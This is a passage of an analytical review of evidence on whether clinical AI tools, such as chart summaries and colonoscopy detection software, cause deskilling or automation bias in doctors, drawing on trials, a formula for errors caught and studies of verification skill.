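The first result is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers, so more of them stayed in the study. The second experiment fixed this with an unaided test at the start, and the gap shrank to six points.

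The reading experiment is the most relevant to charts. Participants answered five practice questions for the SAT, a US college entrance exam, with or without AI, and then three more without it. Those who had used AI answered fewer of the last three correctly and skipped more of them (8% compared with 1%). Skipping could account for up to about half of the gap in correct answers.

These participants could not have forgotten how to read in fifteen minutes. They were probably less willing to make the effort after getting easy answers, and they had little reason to try because their pay did not depend on their score. A doctor with a drowsy patient has a much better reason to keep looking. But the result makes it harder to use unaided performance to detect deskilling. A doctor who does badly in the first few minutes may have lost the skill, or she may just be giving up sooner than she used to.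 Researchers could tell which by testing her again after a few days of unaided work.

As with the programmers, how people used AI mattered. In the second fractions experiment, the 61% who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems without AI. Those who mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the opening test, but people had again chosen how to use the AI.

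### Evidence that AI can help people learn

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI for this task scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test without AI than the others, who averaged 56.3%. Contractor and Reyes estimate that rule-breaking during the test explains about a fifth of this gain. A week later, the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead, though this result was only borderline significant (p = 0.068). The gain faded among the few students who had mostly let AI write for them.

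The AI in this study took over a different part of the work than in Shen and Tamkin, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. The students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching for information, so they got more practice at the activity that taught them the topic. A chart summary takes over the reading and searching, so it could easily have the opposite effect. Using a summary would be more like the student experiment if clinicians spent the time they saved reading the important documents in full.

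A trial with about 100 law students is harder to dismiss because its participants used AI to synthesise source documents. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, AI improved their work by 50% to 70%, and the same students then did better on a legal analysis that everyone completed without AI. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, told Law360 (*In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*) that AI had helped participants understand the governing law better.

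That explanation also limits what we can learn about skill from the trial. The students had learned the law they needed for the later task. A doctor who reads a good summary likewise knows more about her patient when she examines him, but she can still become less able to review the next patient's chart. To find out whether the students had become better or worse at synthesising documents, the researchers would have had to test them without AI on new documents from a different area of law.

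### Reading a summary compared with reading the source

A few experiments have directly compared summaries with original texts. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues gave 206 law students different kinds of help with legal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. AI-written summaries changed neither speed nor quality. When AI highlighted passages within the complaint, students finished 30% faster with no measurable loss of quality. Highlighting might suit chart review too, because clinicians still read the original wording in context, although the software directs their attention.

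AI summaries may reduce understanding most for skilled readers. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes an experiment by Etkin and colleagues in which skilled readers understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original, perhaps because the summaries left out important details. An expert clinician might likewise lose more than a novice, since the expert would have noticed and used the details that the summary omits.

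Repeated AI rewriting removes much more information than a single summary does. In an experiment in *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people answered 81% of factual questions correctly after reading a news article, but only 42% after reading a version that AI had rewritten 100 times. This result would become more relevant if clinicians pasted AI summaries into their notes and the next summary drew on those notes.

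These comparisons measure what people understood from one text. They don't show whether people who rely on summaries get worse at reading originals. No published trial seems to have tested this directly by randomly assigning clinicians to work with or without summaries for several months, then giving both groups unfamiliar charts and no summary.

### From one session to years of practice

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that a good measure of skill should test people unassisted and after a delay, and should include transfer, which means applying the skill to a new problem. It also calls for random assignment wherever possible. Shen and Tamkin tested their engineers within minutes, on the concepts they had just used. Liu and colleagues used new problems but also tested people within minutes. Contractor and Reyes waited a week but asked about the same topic.

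In the model's terms, these experiments provide rough evidence about *a*, the amount people learn from a task, and almost none about *d*, the rate at which they forget, so they are more informative about never-skilling than about deskilling. An engineer who learns less about a new library in half an hour resembles a trainee who learns less from each chart, but neither case shows how long a doctor with twenty years of experience would keep her skill.

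The effects could grow or shrink with time. Small losses on each chart might add up over a three-year residency, or trainees might learn which summaries to distrust and go back to the notes. Experience probably matters too. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not that of junior ones. Someone who already knows what a good draft looks like may be able to learn from the AI's draft.

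Longer studies usually don't use random assignment. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) compares how different cohorts practised and finds a shift consistent with the use of AI, but can't establish that AI caused it. In medicine, research on skill after months of routine AI use has focused on tools other than chart summaries, such as software that points out growths during a colonoscopy.

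## Unaided performance after using other clinical decision aids

The best measurements of how doctors perform without AI after months of working with it come from colonoscopy. In this procedure, an endoscopist passes a flexible camera through the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while searching the lining for small growths called polyps. She removes polyps and sends them to a laboratory because some are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI detection software analyses the camera's picture as she works and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and she decides whether it is one.

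The standard measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Nobody can count the adenomas she overlooks, but adenomas are common enough that a rate far below that of colleagues with similar patients probably means she is missing some. Higher rates are also associated with fewer bowel cancers later. Hospitals can calculate the rate from routine records and switch the software off for some patients, so researchers can measure unaided performance without a special test.

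AI software for colonoscopy usually raises the adenoma detection rate while it is on. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. Zhou's own hospital, Stanford, saw no benefit in a three-month trial, with rates of 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without, and stopped using its software. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a Taiwanese trial of 1,356 people that found a significant gain only in one exploratory subgroup, and very small adenomas accounted for most of that gain.

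### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four centres in Poland who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres installed AI detection software in late 2021 for a randomised trial, and from then on it ran automatically on some days and was off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the three months before installation with those from AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after installation to give the endoscopists time to get used to the software.

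| Period | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before installation, no AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After installation, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After installation, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.6 to 10.5. Only four endoscopists improved. Budzyń and colleagues also compared the odds of finding an adenoma after installation with the odds before. The odds ratio, adjusted for the patients' age and sex, was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), where 1 means no change.

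This was the first study to suggest that routine use of AI could make doctors worse at a task that matters to patients. The result is unlikely to be due to chance, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes, and much else changed in Poland that winter.

### What else changed that winter

Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the software arrived. The centres filled the empty slots with patients waiting for diagnostic colonoscopies, and the number of these procedures rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of about the same length. The endoscopists saw different patients and may have worked to a different schedule, though they were not necessarily busier overall because they had lost their screening work.

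The records show some differences between the patients who had a colonoscopy without AI before and after installation. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which should lower the detection rate, since the endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. But the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the odds ratio (from 0.70 to 0.69), so these differences don't explain the fall in detection. The adjustment was crude, though, because it divided patients into only two age groups, and the records did not give the reason for the colonoscopy for more than a third of them. Zhou expects some confounding to remain, and adds that it is unclear from the paper whether patients were chosen for colonoscopy without AI purely by chance after installation.

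The results with the software switched on also raise doubts about whether the endoscopists lost skill. In an earlier randomised trial that Budzyń and colleagues cite, the same software increased adenoma detection by about 20%. If it did so in Poland, a detection rate of 25.3% with AI would correspond to about 21% without it, close to the 22.4% that the endoscopists achieved unaided. These results could mean that the new patients had fewer adenomas and nobody's skill changed, but they fit equally well if the endoscopists had become worse at searching and the software made up for half of the loss. Data from a similar centre that never installed AI would have helped to decide between these explanations, because its detection rate should have stayed the same if AI caused the drop.

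Budzyń and colleagues also had no data on withdrawal time, the minutes an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel on the way out. Faster inspections find fewer adenomas, so the fall in detection could reflect endoscopists speeding up. They might have done so because they had got used to AI's help, which would make AI the cause, or to get through the waiting list, which would have little to do with AI.

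The fall was also very uneven. According to the published counts, the combined rate at the two centres with the highest starting rates fell from 34.6% to 24.6%, while the combined rate at the other two fell from 22.3% to 19.7%. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean could explain the large drop at the centres that started high. It explains the overall fall less well, because the four centres were not chosen for having unusually high starting rates.

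It is also unclear how much the missed adenomas mattered. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the drop was not statistically significant (P = .07). The average for advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed at 0.06. Endoscopists found six cancers before installation and eight on AI-free days afterwards. If detection did get worse, they probably missed mostly small growths, although advanced adenomas are too rare for 1,443 procedures to rule out a modest decline in their detection.

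### Lost practice or lapsed attention

Even if the fall was real and AI caused it, it would be hard to call it deskilling, because the endoscopists kept practising unaided. They had lost their screening work but still did diagnostic colonoscopies without help every week. They did 648 of these in the after period, compared with 795 before, and the 648 excludes procedures from the settling-in period.

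The detection rate also fell quickly, by 21% in three months. In the model of practice and forgetting, which uses invented numbers, halving an expert's unaided practice for that long would reduce her skill by about 3%, and stopping it altogether would reduce it by 6%. Real forgetting may be faster, but people who have done a task for decades rarely lose a fifth of their ability in three months.

A change in attention is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that endoscopists who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they decide without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen while the software was on, and another in which readers of breast X-rays detected less when they expected computer support. An endoscopist used to watching the centre of the screen and waiting for a box to appear could keep doing so when the software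 is off. This resembles the drop in effort after Liu and colleagues took away their participants' AI assistant.

A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient whether the endoscopist's attention has drifted or their skill has declined, but the remedies are different. An endoscopist whose attention has drifted might recover within days of being reminded, or of working without the software for a while, whereas lost skill takes practice to rebuild. One way to distinguish the two is to remove the software permanently and see whether performance recovers.

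### A trial that took the AI away

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at three outpatient clinics in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed colonoscopies without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed for at least 100 in each phase. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Together they performed 5,013 colonoscopies during the trial.

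Pedersen and colleagues counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Norway's national registry uses this measure because it doesn't depend on a laboratory result. The endoscopist estimates the size by eye, with an instrument of known size beside the polyp.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal | Odds ratio, after removal compared with before AI |
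|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The less experienced endoscopists found more polyps with AI, and neither group changed significantly after it was removed. Six of the 13 endoscopists did worse after removal than before they first used AI, five did better, and two did about the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

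The rise from 31.9% to 36.3% among the less experienced endoscopists mostly reflects a change in who did the procedures rather than learning. Three of the seven performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, and all three had started with below-average detection rates. If every endoscopist had kept their own starting rate, the group would still have reached 35.8% in the last phase, because those with higher starting rates did more of the procedures. The odds ratio adjusts for differences between endoscopists, so it is close to 1.

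The lack of a significant change in the trial doesn't rule out a decline that would matter. At the lower end of the confidence intervals, the less experienced group's rate would have fallen from 31.9% to 27.0%, and the experienced group's from 28.3% to 23.1%. These losses of about 5 percentage points are not much smaller than the 6.0-point loss in Poland. An odds ratio of 0.8 would be consistent with both studies. A rough comparison of the Polish result with the one for experienced Norwegian endoscopists gives P = .07, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

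Easier cases and ordinary learning could also have hidden some harm from the software among the less experienced endoscopists. Their patients in the last phase were older (median age 61 rather than 56), and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes make polyps more likely, and the odds ratio for the last phase does not adjust for them. These endoscopists also had about 17 more months of experience by then, which should have improved their rates with or without AI. The result for the experienced group is more trustworthy because their patients changed less and they had less left to learn.

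Both studies could be right. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work by endoscopists who were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland may be temporary and disappear after AI is removed. Their own last phase was too long to test this well, since a lapse over the first 20 procedures would barely change an average over more than 100. The studies also measured different outcomes. If the Polish endoscopists were missing mostly tiny adenomas, a trial that ignored polyps under 5 millimetres would not have detected the same problem.

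The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have relied very little on the software. It didn't help them find more polyps, and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that some of them disliked it. Some endoscopists found its alert sound disturbing. A doctor who ignores a tool is unlikely to become dependent on it, so the trial provides less evidence about experienced doctors who trust their software.

### Endoscopists who may have learned from AI

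A study from Japan followed endoscopists for longer. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) report results from 2021 to 2023 at a centre that installed detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms. They matched 2,356 colonoscopies with AI to 2,356 without it, on similar patients. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) puts the number of endoscopists at 53.

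The team kept a running total for each group of endoscopists to track whether detection improved or worsened. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software was introduced continued to improve in procedures done without it. Those below 25% showed no significant change. Unaided performance did not decline in either group over three years, even though these endoscopists, like those in Poland, switched between working with and without AI.

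The improvement may have had nothing to do with AI. Endoscopists get better over three years anyway, and no group at the centre worked without AI throughout. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues accept that the direct effect of the software is difficult to separate from any skill endoscopists gained by using it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the findings, also points out that the study included no beginners and that some of the researchers had developed the software.

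Henry and East question the measure itself in the letter that prompted the reply, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026). They noticed that endoscopists in the Japanese study found more invasive cancers without AI than with it (31 and 16, according to the reply). They suggest that the software may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. Okumura and colleagues answer that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, large enough to see without help, and that the patients probably differed in ways the matching had missed. Such differences seem likely, but they also weaken the main result, because the patients may have differed in their adenomas too.

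Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, provide the only evidence here about people who learned with AI from the start. They retrospectively examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each of six endoscopists from one Polish centre performed without AI after training. Three had trained with detection software and three without it, and each had completed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies.

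The endoscopists trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions (12.5% compared with 7.1%), which are flatter and harder to see. This is the opposite of never-skilling. Orzeszko and colleagues think that frequent alerts, including false ones, taught the trainees to inspect the bowel thoroughly. The trainees' withdrawal times were about a minute longer, which is consistent with this explanation, although 38% of those times were missing from the records.

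This study is much weaker than its 6,000 patients make it look, because it effectively compares three endoscopists with three others. Trainees' detection rates vary widely, from 14% to 36% in earlier research that Orzeszko and colleagues cite. If newly trained endoscopists vary around their average with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, two random groups of three would differ by 5 points or more about 30% of the time. The two groups may also have had different teachers, and nobody recorded how well the trainees performed before or during their training.

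| Study | Endoscopists | Unaided colonoscopies compared | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | Before AI, and on AI-free days soon after it arrived | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Patients and schedules changed at the same time |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced, 7 less so | Before AI, and after its removal | No significant change | Can't exclude a fall of about 5 points |
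| Okumura and colleagues | 53, no beginners | AI-free procedures over three years | Better detectors improved, others did not change | Nobody worked without AI throughout |
| Orzeszko and colleagues | 6 newly trained | First 1,000 after training with or without AI | 35.5% with AI training, 30.3% without | Only three people in each group |

None of these teams randomly assigned endoscopists to work with or without AI for months and then tested both groups unaided. A trial registered by the University of Thessaly, *Colonoscopy TRaining With or Without Artificial INtelligence Among Endoscopy Residents*, will do this with trainees and measure how many adenomas they miss at the end of their first year. But its planned enrollment is only 10 people, so it will have the same sample-size problem as the comparison of six.

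On balance, the colonoscopy evidence makes a large, lasting loss of skill unlikely among experienced endoscopists, though a modest loss or a short-lived lapse when the software is off remains possible. The evidence on trainees is too limited to show whether AI helps or harms them.

### X-rays, electrocardiograms and electronic records

Evidence on other decision aids is older or less direct, and little of it measures skill with the aid switched off.

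*Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which eight radiology residents scored the severity of lung damage on 150 chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19, without AI, with AI on request, and with AI always shown. AI reduced their errors and brought their scores closer together, and they mostly resisted its larger mistakes. The researchers treated this resistance as a sign that the residents had avoided deskilling, but in the terms used here it is a lack of automation bias. Because the study measured what residents could do with help, it provides little evidence about how well they would score X-rays without AI after using it for a year.

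Electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, should be a better test, because the machines have printed a computer's interpretation beside the tracing for decades and many of today's doctors have never worked without one. In 2003, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti showed that medical residents were more likely to accept a wrong interpretation when the computer had printed it, which again is evidence of automation bias. Cook, Oh and Pusic came closer to measuring skill in a 2020 review that pooled tests of how accurately people read electrocardiograms. The median score was about 56% for residents and 69% for practising physicians.

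We can't tell from these low scores whether printed interpretations have weakened doctors' skill, because no one seems to have tested comparable doctors before the machines offered interpretations. Electrocardiograms are hard to read, and doctors outside cardiology may never have been much better at it. Hospitals missed their chance to get a baseline when they bought the machines, and they could easily make the same mistake with AI summaries.

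Timothy Hoff's 2011 study is the closest in subject to chart review, but it reports physicians' opinions. Hoff interviewed 78 US primary care physicians about electronic records and clinical guidelines, both fairly new to many practices at the time. Some described knowing less, feeling less confident in their decisions and treating patients more as types than as individuals. They also described ways of adapting to the new tools.

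These accounts are a useful source of ideas because doctors may notice changes in their own work that no test would capture. But they don't show that anyone's skill declined. The Stanford physicians overestimated the time they saved with AI drafts, and time saved is much easier to judge than one's own ability. People may also blame a new computer system for losses that come from age, workload or a change of job.

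### How much carries over to chart review

Finding polyps and reviewing charts are very different tasks. An endoscopist searches for the same few kinds of growth in every patient, several times a day, and a pathologist examines what she removes. A doctor reviewing a chart has a different question for each patient, and no laboratory test will show that she has misunderstood the history. Finding polyps depends mainly on vision and camera handling, whereas chart review depends on remembering what should be in the file and working out why it is missing.

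Casner and colleagues found that pilots' manual skills held up better than their cognitive skills. If the same is true of doctors, skill at chart review should fade faster than skill at polyp detection. The Norwegian trial found no clear decline among endoscopists, but that would then be only weak reassurance about chart review, because the trial did not test their ability to piece together a patient's history.

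In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) similarly distinguishes detection tasks, which have clear limits, from open-ended diagnostic reasoning. In the trials he reviewed, AI helped doctors detect cancers and adenomas. But in the one randomised trial of open-ended reasoning, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, even though the model scored 92% on its own. These trials measured performance with AI, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Still, they are a reason not to assume that doctors will use AI, or change, in the same way when the task is less well defined.

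The tools also take over different amounts of work. Detection software leaves the camera's picture on the screen, and the endoscopist still has to steer through the whole bowel, clean the lining and look behind each fold, so she keeps practising nearly everything she would need without the software. A chart summary lets the doctor leave the notes unopened. The equivalent in colonoscopy would be software that analysed the video in her place and listed the polyps. No study of endoscopists has tested anything like that, so the colonoscopy results are weak evidence of what happens when people stop practising most of a task.

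This difference also makes the encouraging results harder to apply to chart summaries. When a box appears around a polyp that a trainee has overlooked, she immediately sees what she missed and what surrounds it. If Orzeszko and colleagues are right that alerts taught their trainees to look more carefully, this feedback is probably why. A summary that says "apixaban restarted 28 March" gives the trainee the fact without showing her where to look for such facts. A link to the faxed letter would work more like the box, provided she clicked on it. If the summary omits the restart, she gets no feedback. Polyp software that misses an adenoma also gives no feedback, but the endoscopist is still looking at the lining where the adenoma is.

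The possible lapse in attention is the finding most likely to carry over to chart review, because it doesn't depend on the task. A doctor who has a summary every day may search the record less carefully when the system is down or when she takes a shift at a hospital without one. If the Polish result is real, this could begin within months, long before she has forgotten how to read a chart. The lapse might also pass quickly, so hospitals would need to follow her unaided work beyond a single bad week to see whether it recovered.

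To study the effect of AI summaries, a hospital could switch them on and off by date, as the Polish centres did with their colonoscopy software. It would need some units without summaries for comparison, and it should start measuring before anyone gets the tool. Audit logs would then show whether doctors opened different notes on days without summaries.

Measuring how well they read those notes would be harder, because chart review has no routine measure equivalent to the adenoma detection rate. Researchers would have to decide which facts in a chart a careful reader ought to find. They would also have to avoid the problem that Henry and East raise about colonoscopy, where a tiny adenoma counts as much as a large one. A count of facts found would give a high score to a doctor who listed ten old diagnoses but missed the letter that restarted the apixaban.

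## Why checking a summary takes chart-reading skill

Losing some skill at chart review would matter less if clinicians could still catch the mistakes in a summary. Their ability to do so depends largely on the type of mistake.

Suppose a man comes to a clinic a month after a hospital stay for pneumonia. His AI summary reads: "Chest CT confirmed pneumonia. Completed seven days of amoxicillin. Recovered well." In fact, his doctors stopped the amoxicillin on day four because he developed a rash. The radiologist also saw a small lung nodule on the CT and advised a repeat scan in three months in case it was cancer. The summary is wrong about the drug and omits the nodule.

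### Following a link and looking for a gap

The doctor can check the statement about amoxicillin by clicking its source link, which opens the progress note from day four. This takes seconds and requires little knowledge of how the record works. But she has to decide that the statement is worth checking and recognise that the rash may mean an allergy. A link can also mislead her if it opens an outdated note, as in the apixaban case.

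No link leads to the nodule. The one beside "Chest CT confirmed pneumonia" opens the discharge note, which mentions only the pneumonia, so that statement passes the check. To find the nodule, the doctor has to do the following:

1. Remember that scans often show things nobody was looking for, and that later notes tend to leave them out.
2. Find the radiologist's full report, which is filed separately from the notes.
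3. Read past the description of the pneumonia to the advice at the end.
4. Notice that the summary doesn't mention the nodule.
5. Search the orders for a repeat scan. If nobody ordered one, no document will tell her so, and she has to infer it from finding nothing.

This is ordinary chart review, and the summary helps only by telling her that a scan took place. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) explain in *OmitEHR* that omissions are harder to detect than false statements because there is no fixed set of claims to verify. A summary with twenty statements gives the reader twenty things to check, but anything in the record could be missing from it. They cite an evaluation of GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits in which 47% had omissions and 42% had hallucinations, so a clinician who checked only the summary's statements would miss many of the errors.

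### How many errors a check catches

A simple formula separates how often clinicians check from how well they do it:

**Errors caught = errors × r × s**

Here r is the share of summaries for which the clinician opens the record, and s is the chance that she then finds the error. Suppose 30 summaries contain one serious error each. A skilled clinician who opens half the records (r = 0.5) and finds 80% of the errors in them (s = 0.8) catches 12. A less skilled colleague who opens every record (r = 1) but finds only 30% of the errors (s = 0.3) catches 9. He would need to find 40% to match her. A hospital that told its clinicians to open every record might therefore catch fewer errors than it did when they were better at reading charts.

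These values are invented, and a single value of s does not distinguish false statements from omissions. The next table divides the same 30 errors by type, again with invented rates.

| Type of error | Number | Skilled clinician's s | She catches (r = 0.5) | Less skilled clinician's s | He catches (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | 10 | 0.90 | 4.5 | 0.60 | 6 |
| Omissions | 20 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 0.15 | 3 |
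| All | 30 | 0.80 | 12 | 0.30 | 9 |

The less skilled clinician catches more of the false statements, because following links mostly takes diligence, but he catches fewer than half as many omissions as the more skilled clinician. If the hospital looked only at false statements, it would think he was the better checker.

In practice, r and s affect each other. A clinician who opens twice as many records in the same time has half as long for each, so she will probably find less in each one. Skill also affects how often people check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites research in which people deferred more to AI when its output was harder to verify, and notes that junior trainees agree with wrong output more often. Checking is harder for a less skilled reader, so losing skill could lower both r and s. But a skilled reader may open the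 record when a summary looks odd, and would catch more than the formula predicts.

### Finding planted problems in a record

The best estimates of s come from tests without AI at Oregon Health and Science University. Stephenson, Gorsuch and colleagues built two fictional intensive-care patients in the hospital's record software for *Participation in EHR based simulation improves recognition of patient safety issues* (2014). Each chart contained 14 safety issues, such as an antibiotic dose that did not suit the patient's kidney function, or a blood pressure that had changed over more than a day. Each of the 116 participants, all doctors in training, received a short written handover, spent ten minutes reviewing the chart and then presented the patient to a researcher, who counted the issues they had found.

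| Participants | Number | Issues found |
|---|---|---|
| Interns (first year) | 55 | 30% |
| Residents (later years) | 35 | 42% |
| Fellows (training in a specialty) | 26 | 49% |

Everyone had a brief summary and then opened the record, so the task was much like verification with r = 1. The overall score was about 39% on both charts. The interns scored 30%, which happens to match the lower value of s in the invented example. The gap between interns and fellows is what we would expect if practice improves chart review, but fellows also know more medicine, and the team's smaller pilot found no difference by level of training.

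The tests suggest that knowing where to look in a chart matters. In the pilot, reported in *Use of simulation to assess electronic health record safety* (2013), participants who used more screens did better. Only 32% noticed the wrong antibiotic dose. *The Impact of Electronic Health Record–Based Simulation During Intern Boot Camp* reports that later tests tracked residents' eye movements and screen use, and linked using particular screens to finding more of the issues.

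After each test, Stephenson and colleagues showed participants what they had missed and which screens would have revealed it. Twenty-five people came back at least a week later, most of them after more than a month, and reviewed the other chart. Their average score rose from 40% to 63%, higher than the fellows scored on their first attempt. Of those who returned, 48% noticed the wrong antibiotic dose, compared with 21% of first-time participants.

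Some of this improvement probably came from familiarity with the test. The two charts shared three themes, including antibiotic doses, and anyone returning for the second one knew it contained hidden problems. A clinician who opens an AI summary usually has no such warning. Many of the misses were still avoidable, since the same people found far more after one lesson.

These participants had no AI tool to defer to, so they must have missed things because they lacked skill, time or suspicion. Ten minutes is a short time to review an intensive-care chart, since a patient can generate more than 1,400 items of data a day, but it is longer than most clinicians would spend checking a summary. Doctors also can't assume that somebody else on the team will notice what they miss. Bierman, McGrath and colleagues (2018) describe earlier tests in which every professional group on intensive-care rounds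 had significant blind spots when reading the record alone.

### Residents editing AI drafts

In an experiment at NYU Langone, Small and colleagues tested what happens when doctors correct an AI draft. They chose 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023, each lasting four to eight days. For each admission, they had one hospital course written by the patient's clinicians and another generated by Epic's tool, which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

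Ten residents edited the AI and clinician drafts without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes to review the patient's record and three minutes to improve each draft. They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the clinicians' text. Their edits also changed the meaning of the AI drafts about half as much, according to an automated measure (2.4% compared with 4.9%).

Eight hospitalists, doctors who specialise in hospital patients, then compared the edited versions, also after ten minutes with the record. Two of them rated each pair, for a total of 200 comparisons. They found the AI versions more complete but somewhat more likely to contain false statements.

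| Which edited version had fewer false statements? | Comparisons (of 200) |
|---|---|
| No difference | 129 |
| The clinicians' version | 52 |
| The AI version | 19 |

The difference was slight in 43 of the 52 comparisons that favoured the clinicians. Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now.

The residents may have edited the AI drafts lightly because they trusted them too much, or because the drafts needed less work. We can't tell which from the experiment, because the hospitalists rated only the edited versions. If an AI draft ended up with two errors, the resident may have removed eight others or none, so we can't calculate s. Differences in skill between editors are unlikely to explain the result, since the same residents edited both kinds of draft. Either deference or a larger number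 of initial errors in the AI drafts could explain it.

Many of the errors were hard to catch without knowing the record well. The hospitalists attributed many of them to awkward wording and to events in the wrong order. A sentence that puts a fever before an operation rather than after it still reads well, and an editor will notice the mistake only if she has worked out the sequence herself. The models could not process a whole hospital stay at once, so the tool had to summarise its own summaries, which often scrambled the chronology. Newer models no longer need this workaround.

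Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* reports that the hospital has since linked every fact in these summaries to the original note. This should help with false statements, where the AI drafts did worse. The hospitalists rated the AI drafts higher for completeness, which is reassuring about omissions, but they also had only ten minutes per record and may have missed some of the same facts as the residents.

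### When the AI is wrong

Experiments with medical images can separate skill from deference more clearly, because researchers know the right answer and can test the same person with and without AI. The best-known experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), did not test the same people both ways. Sánchez describes how they asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

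| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost identically when the AI's suggestions were correct. Experience made a visible difference only when a suggestion was wrong, so a hospital that judged its radiologists by their usual results with AI could easily miss a loss of skill.

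The experiment can't show whether the very experienced readers did better because they saw more in the image or because they were more willing to disagree with the suggestions. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so there are no unaided scores to compare against. The error rate of 30% was much higher than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

A smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided readings. Nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without AI, including some that the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Without AI, the inexperienced group and the very experienced group each rated the falsely marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings. With AI, the count fell to 7 for the inexperienced group and stayed at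 19 for the very experienced group. The two groups seem to have been equally able to judge these scans alone, which suggests that the inexperienced readers were deferring to the AI. However, 30 readings per group are too few to rule out a modest difference in skill.

The closest parallel to an omission comes from a study of breast screening in the UK's National Health Service, also described by Sánchez. Ten readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. These readers had the skill to find most of the cancers but often didn't use it when the AI hadn't marked them. Similarly, a doctor's unaided score on a chart could overstate her value of s when she has a summary.

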